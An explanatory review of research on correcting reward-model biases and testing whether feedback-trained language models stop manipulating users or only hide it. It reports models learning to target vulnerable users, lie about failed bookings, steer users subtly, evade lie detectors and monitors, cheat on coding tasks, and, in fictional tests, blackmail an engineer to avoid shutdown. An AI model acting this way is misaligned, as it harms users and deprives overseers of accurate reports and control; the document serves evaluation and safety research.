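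Measures based on rankings, such as accuracy, also fail to detect changes in the scale of a reward model's scores. Halving all the scores leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. At β = 0.25, a score lead of 0.5 multiplies an answer's odds by 7.4, and halving that lead reduces the factor to 2.7. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so a correction may appear to reduce reward hacking when it has mostly weakened optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend publishing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, which would reveal such a change.

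The choice of audit set can also affect the correction. If the reward levels off with length, as Zhao and colleagues found, a straight-line penalty fitted to short answers will be too severe for long ones. In a simulation with a curved reward, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average of the audit set and refitted the correction, which changed the outcome from harmful substitution to success with side effects.

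### What measurements can settle it

A second theorem shows that developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the answers of the two trained policies. They need the change in average true reward and the change in the average of each spurious feature other than the targeted one. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined using exactly these averages. The measurements are still hard to make, especially for true reward, which usually takes a lot of work to score.

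The developer can use best-of-N selection or a short training run instead of full training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and repeating the test with two starting models from different families. The judge of quality should not use the same specification as the reward, since it might then approve the same tricks. These measurements require only the policies before and after the change, so they also work for DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct.

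With finite samples, small differences will appear by chance, so the developer has to decide how large a change must be to count. If the true reward rises by 1 point with a margin of error of 2, the data don't support a claim of success. Checking many features also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because they would rather flag a harmless change than miss a substitution.

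Averages can also hide changes. If a policy became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence could stay the same while its answers became more misleading.

### Two published repairs under selection

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two length corrections, the fitted curve from Huang and colleagues and the projection from Fein and colleagues, on the five reward models that Fein's group had audited. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best.

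Across all prompts, the fitted curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. The results were much worse among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers that best-of-N selection compares. The length-adjusted win rates below compare answers chosen with the fitted curve against answers chosen by the original reward model.

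| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, original | With fitted curve | With projection | Win rate with fitted curve | GSM8K accuracy with fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
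| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

All four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the new preference was stronger than the original one. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five models were left with a bias towards longer answers.

Removing a length trend across prompts can create one within each prompt. Suppose the answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 tokens and both score 1, while the answers to a hard question have 400 and 500 tokens and both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score on either question. But the best-fit line through all four points rises by 0.6 per 100 tokens, so after it is subtracted, the longer answer to each question scores 0.6 less than the shorter one.

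The harm to selection was modest. The fitted curve lowered the win rate significantly below 50% for two reward models, but only to 48.7% and 48.2%, and raised it slightly above 50% for two others. The clearest loss was a 3.6-point drop on GSM8K for AllenAI's model. Even the length-adjusted win rate is not a fully independent measure of quality. Yuan and colleagues (2025) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length requested in the instructions.

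The re-test also does not show that another bias replaced length. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so the two losses could reflect overcorrection or substitution. The results do show that a correction can almost eliminate a bias on the usual audit measure and still strengthen or reverse it in the comparisons that determine which answer is selected.

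Projection did better on AlpacaEval, but the comparison was not neutral. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer worked on both the projection method and the re-test, while none of the fitted curve's inventors took part. Projection also learns its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation suits it. The researchers ran the fitted curve at one standard strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. To their credit, they report that their own method failed on AllenAI's model, where it had the lowest win rate in the whole test.

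### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works that propose or test corrections for biased rewards. None provided enough evidence to establish that a correction worked without side effects.

In five of the works, the true reward fell in at least one setting. The evidence for two of these, the fitted curve and the projection, comes from the re-test. A third is the data balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried. When Bu and colleagues repeated it in 2025, an AI judge preferred the resulting policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 45%. Reinforcement learning with balanced data had shortened the model's average answer from 198 tokens to 125.

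The classification sometimes depends on judgement. In 2024, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and at one setting of β the win rate of their summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. They described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither group can tell how much another run would have differed.

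Twelve more works reported better policies but did not adequately measure what else had changed. They include ODIN, the small bias-only expert of Shen and colleagues, and the fitted curve that Zhao and colleagues built into training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* came closer than most by also tracking answer length and refusals of harmless requests. These refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common with its reward model than with an ordinary one. None of the 30 works measured how confident the optimised policy's answers were, although confidence is one of the features a length penalty is most likely to affect.

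ODIN also did no better than ordinary training in two later attempts to repeat its results, though both have weaknesses. Bu and colleagues found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 31%, but they compared policies at the same training step, whereas the ODIN paper compared them at the same answer length. Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a win rate of 12.2% for ODIN and 19.0% for the uncorrected reward, but their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, which suggests a faulty reimplementation.

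The remaining 13 works either did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward or did not measure it. One example is Papadatos and Freedman's work on a sycophancy probe.

Some of these methods may well work as intended despite the missing measurement. The survey's standard, which Lamparth and colleagues set themselves, is also so demanding that their own re-test would not meet it.

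### Correcting several features at once

Correcting for length, confidence and sycophancy together leaves fewer known biases for optimisation to shift to, but the theorem about audit scores still applies. Even if a reward shows no reliance on any of the three in the audit set, a policy trained on it may give answers that change in all three.

Links between features vary, which also makes joint corrections harder to design. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that an AI judge read as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy in that setting. But the researchers found no reliable link with length when they instead measured endorsement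 by each model's separate one-word verdict on the poster.

Beigi and colleagues found the opposite link when they trained a policy to exploit only length or only sycophancy, which also increased the other. In a shorter abstract of their paper on the ICML conference website, Lamparth and colleagues describe the link between length and sycophancy as reversing when human and AI judges disagree, but the full paper reports the Reddit result instead. Developers therefore can't assume that shortening answers will make a model more or less sycophantic, and have to measure the effect in the model they are using.

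A joint correction can also remove useful information that two features share. If a model writes longer answers when it is unsure, length and hedging both indicate uncertainty, and a reward that corrects for both may no longer reflect that uncertainty at all.

A developer's results cover only the features they track. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used an automated search to look for unnoticed biases in Skywork Llama 8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. They tested 17 candidate features by rewriting answers without changing their length. Ten of the features raised the reward model's scores even though a strong AI judge rated them as undesirable. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model, but if it began to invent quotations after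 a length penalty, checks on length, confidence and sycophancy could all miss the change.

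## How can one tell whether manipulation has been reduced or only hidden?

A correction can improve every routine score and still leave some people worse off. A policy may stop flattering most users but continue with the few who reward it, or it may stop lying and steer people in ways that are harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning of both outcomes in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on the approval of simulated users, then tried to remove the manipulation that resulted. The models are old, but the experiment shows that tests of newer corrections have to check for both outcomes.

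### Four settings and a simulated user

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small chat model that already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment and treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, an algorithm that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs of answers.

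| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for what the user already wants to do | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking: a user wants a flight, hotel or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, ask for more details or cast doubt on the plan |
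| Action advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Advice that led the user to try it, because the simulated user then had a good experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: a user asks about a political topic | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations, except some about action advice. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. User satisfaction rose throughout training.

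### Harm for two users in a hundred

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for bookings, since no customer could see that the tool had failed, but less so for therapy, where many people would object to a chatbot encouraging harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy runs with a mixture of users. Some had profiles suggesting a chatbot could easily convince them, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly.

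An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this.

| Policy | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 6 | 7 | 6.98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Targeting has the highest average rating, but by only 0.06 points, which a developer would hardly notice. If the model can't tell who it is talking to, encouragement has the higher expected rating when the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 62.5%.

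The cue that identifies vulnerable users can be arbitrary. In one run, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when profiles described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful. In another run, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out each user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

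### Repairs that improved the wrong numbers

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Even at 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

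After filtering in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. This behaviour is subtler, because a customer will eventually discover that a reservation doesn't exist but may never realise that a chatbot discouraged a trip to avoid admitting an error. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions described hiding such errors as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained.

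Standard benchmarks detected little of the harmful behaviour. The researchers used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one based on quiz questions and the other on feedback on users' work. Scores often stayed the same even when every user in training had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data made the models look safer on the benchmarks, but they remained harmful in the therapy setting. Harmful behaviour also appeared outside the setting used in training, as the model trained on action advice also lied about failed bookings.

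The models' written reasoning was no more reliable as evidence. When the researchers asked a model trained in the therapy setting to explain its goals before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who argue for what they already want to do.

### How much can simulated users prove?

No real person took part, which is an obvious objection. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that always turn out well. They reply that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, because a model can learn in training to single out that minority. Users might reward such replies because they want validation, think only of the short term or can't see what the chatbot has done. They also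 argue that repeatedly deploying such models to real users would be costly and ethically difficult, and cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from people in a less risky setting.

This is good evidence that such harm can happen, but it does not show how often it does. That depends on how many real users give such feedback and how much weight a company puts on it.

Later work with real users supports part of the argument. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received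 a thumbs-up more often than average. Some real users therefore approve of replies that may harm them, but the data can't show whether training on approval caused those replies.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a reward model to predict which replies real users would mark with a heart, and gave it varying weight in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In a live test, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the baseline, though the absolute rate rose only from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages. Its helpfulness, as scored by another reward model, fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye when users were not ending the conversation, because users often give a heart at the end of one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

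These are milder faults than encouraging an addiction. Han and colleagues broke the live results down by type of conversation rather than type of user, so they can't confirm or rule out targeting. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Relationships were also among the subjects where Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for distortion.

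The training algorithm and the model matter too. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards vulnerable users than towards the others, and correlated the largest gap during training with the model's size and its earlier score on a sycophancy benchmark.

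| Setting | Correlation of harm gap with model size | Correlation of harm gap with benchmark score (higher means less sycophantic) |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Politics | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more harmful in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting step by step to resemble therapy. Larger models became more careful when the prompt cast them as therapists and stated that the user was vulnerable. When only the user's writing style revealed a wish for validation, larger models were better at noticing and exploiting that wish. Six other safety benchmarks predicted the harm poorly, and the sycophancy score predicted it strongly only for action advice.

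Several larger models did little or no harm in the therapy setting, which Williams and colleagues had found easy to corrupt. One possible reason is that Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares a few answers to the same prompt and so mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the highest-rated conversations from 160 different prompts, so one rare harmful reply could enter the training data. Safety training also helped, since two models of similar size without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models.

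### What a convincing test would measure

Suppose a developer has corrected the reward for a booking assistant, and the assistant now lies less often about failed bookings. The table lists seven things to measure and a failure that each could reveal.

| What to measure | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| The trained model's own answers | The reward model ranks honesty above lying in prepared examples, but the assistant has found another kind of reply that scores higher than either |
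| Features that the correction did not target | The assistant no longer lies, but talks customers out of booking |
| People's accuracy at spotting errors | Customers approve of the replies because they can't tell which bookings failed |
| Outcomes after the conversation | Customers leave satisfied and find no room when they reach the hotel |
| Results by type of user | The assistant is honest with most customers and lies to those who never check |
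| A measure kept out of training | The assistant has learned what the training judge accepts |
| Situations unlike the training ones | The assistant admits that a booking failed but lies about a failed refund |

A developer needs to check the trained model's own answers, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed audit set can't show what a policy will learn. Tests of the starting model can't show this either. In the therapy experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no harm gap. By the end of training, the 4-billion model had a larger gap than the two smallest models in the experiments, while the 7- and 14-billion models remained much safer.

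The test conversations should also resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that most safety tests cover too little, don't represent real use and are easy to recognise as tests. Their alternative resembles OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, in which the new model rewrote replies in real conversations. But the user's messages there respond to the old model, so this method can't show where the new one would lead a user over several turns.

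Meta's experiment shows how easily training can change a feature it doesn't target. Han and colleagues had checked that their reward model hardly favoured longer replies, and the most strongly trained version wrote replies only 2% shorter than the baseline's. A developer tracking only length would have missed that the model sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The team found some of these changes by reading replies, which can reveal faults missing from a prepared list.

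A developer can measure how well people spot errors by having them judge answers already known to be right or wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. Approval rates can't replace this measurement. Suppose people approve 70 of 100 answers from each of two models. They accept 65 of the first model's 70 right answers and 5 of its 30 wrong ones, but 47 of the second model's 50 right answers and 23 of its 50 wrong ones. Despite equal approval, people accept 17% of the first model's mistakes and 46% of the second's. Counting manipulative phrases isn't enough either, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't always match how well it succeeds.

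Asking people later whether they were satisfied is not enough to measure outcomes. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or helped to word, and many regretted it at once. In about 50 other cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs, and some acted on them, for instance by ending relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. A later satisfaction survey would probably detect many of the regretted messages and miss most of the false beliefs. The researchers could see only what users reported in the same conversation, so the two counts don't show how common either problem is.

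### Looking for the users who are treated differently

An average can almost completely hide targeted harm. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a model gives harmful replies to 90% of them and no one else, the overall rate is 1.8%. A random sample of 150 conversations would include about three vulnerable users, and an evaluator could dismiss two or three bad replies as accidents. A sample of 150 vulnerable users would produce about 135 harmful replies.

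Knowing which users to sample is difficult. A developer who grouped users by signs of gullibility would have missed the model that targeted people who liked red. A developer can instead change a single detail in a user's profile, keep the rest of the conversation the same and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues did this for a user considering drugs to get through a week of work. Their trained model encouraged the drug use when the user's traits suggested dependence on the chatbot, and advised against it when the traits suggested openness to alternatives. This method shows clearly that a detail matters, but someone has to think of testing that detail first. Developers can also examine the highest-rated conversations from training, since any targeted behaviour learned there must have been rewarded in some conversations.

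### A measure kept out of training

A policy can learn the mistakes of the model that rewards it, so Eshuijs and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to supply the reward and a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge harm. The three researchers also rated 150 replies without seeing the judge's scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with them was 0.79, close to their 0.81 with one another. However, the judge rated replies in the therapy and advice settings as less harmful than the researchers did, so it was more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them was safe.

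Separate judges can also share a weakness. In the booking experiments, an AI judge missed subtle steering even when it had the full record, and another model might miss the same thing. A factual record, such as one showing whether a reservation exists, is a better check where one is available.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations face the same problem once developers use them in training. Two studies from the research organisation FAR.AI tested this. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that the trained model could become honest or learn to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy, how much the model explored new answers during training and how strongly the KL penalty held it near an honest starting point. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that concealment could also arise in a more realistic coding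 task, but that strong enough KL and detector penalties together could produce an honest model.

A detector can provide a useful training signal, but if it finds no manipulation after the model has been trained with it, that is weak evidence that the model is honest. A detector that was not used in training would be more independent but not necessarily reliable, as the failed probe in the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed.

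### Situations unlike the training ones

Anthropic found that training on test-like cases had limits when it tried to correct a serious fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some of the training data showed the AI facing dilemmas much like those in the tests and behaving well. In another set, called "difficult advice", a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

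| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the models differed in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. In that audit, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misaligned behaviour, while the model trained on difficult advice did best of those compared. A developer who had only the test scores might have chosen the model with the narrower improvement, and could no longer have used the test as a warning sign.

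The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is better evidence about the cause.

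Other broad training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety conversations also somewhat sped up training against the fault.

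Unfamiliar training data is not enough by itself. In a last step, Claude rewrote the difficult-advice answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The researchers also designed the data from a summary of the behaviour that worried them. The experiment concerned blackmail and sabotage by AI agents, so whether the result extends to flattery or overconfidence in conversation is still unknown.

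Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack a reward when training reinforces hacking. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested that case in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking those rules.

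One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests posed as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models trained on the constitution. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. Rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. In another experiment, models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on coding tasks, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

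Giving reasons for the rules made little difference in these experiments. However, the version with reasons derived its rules from American interests rather than from ordinary ethical arguments, which weakens the evidence against teaching reasons. Some of the earlier training survived, as the models trained on the constitution still gamed the grading less often than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding exercises.

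Good character training may therefore carry over to situations where nothing rewards misbehaviour, but still fail where the reward favours it. If a developer audits a model after such training and then continues with reinforcement learning on users' approval, they have to repeat the audit on the final model.
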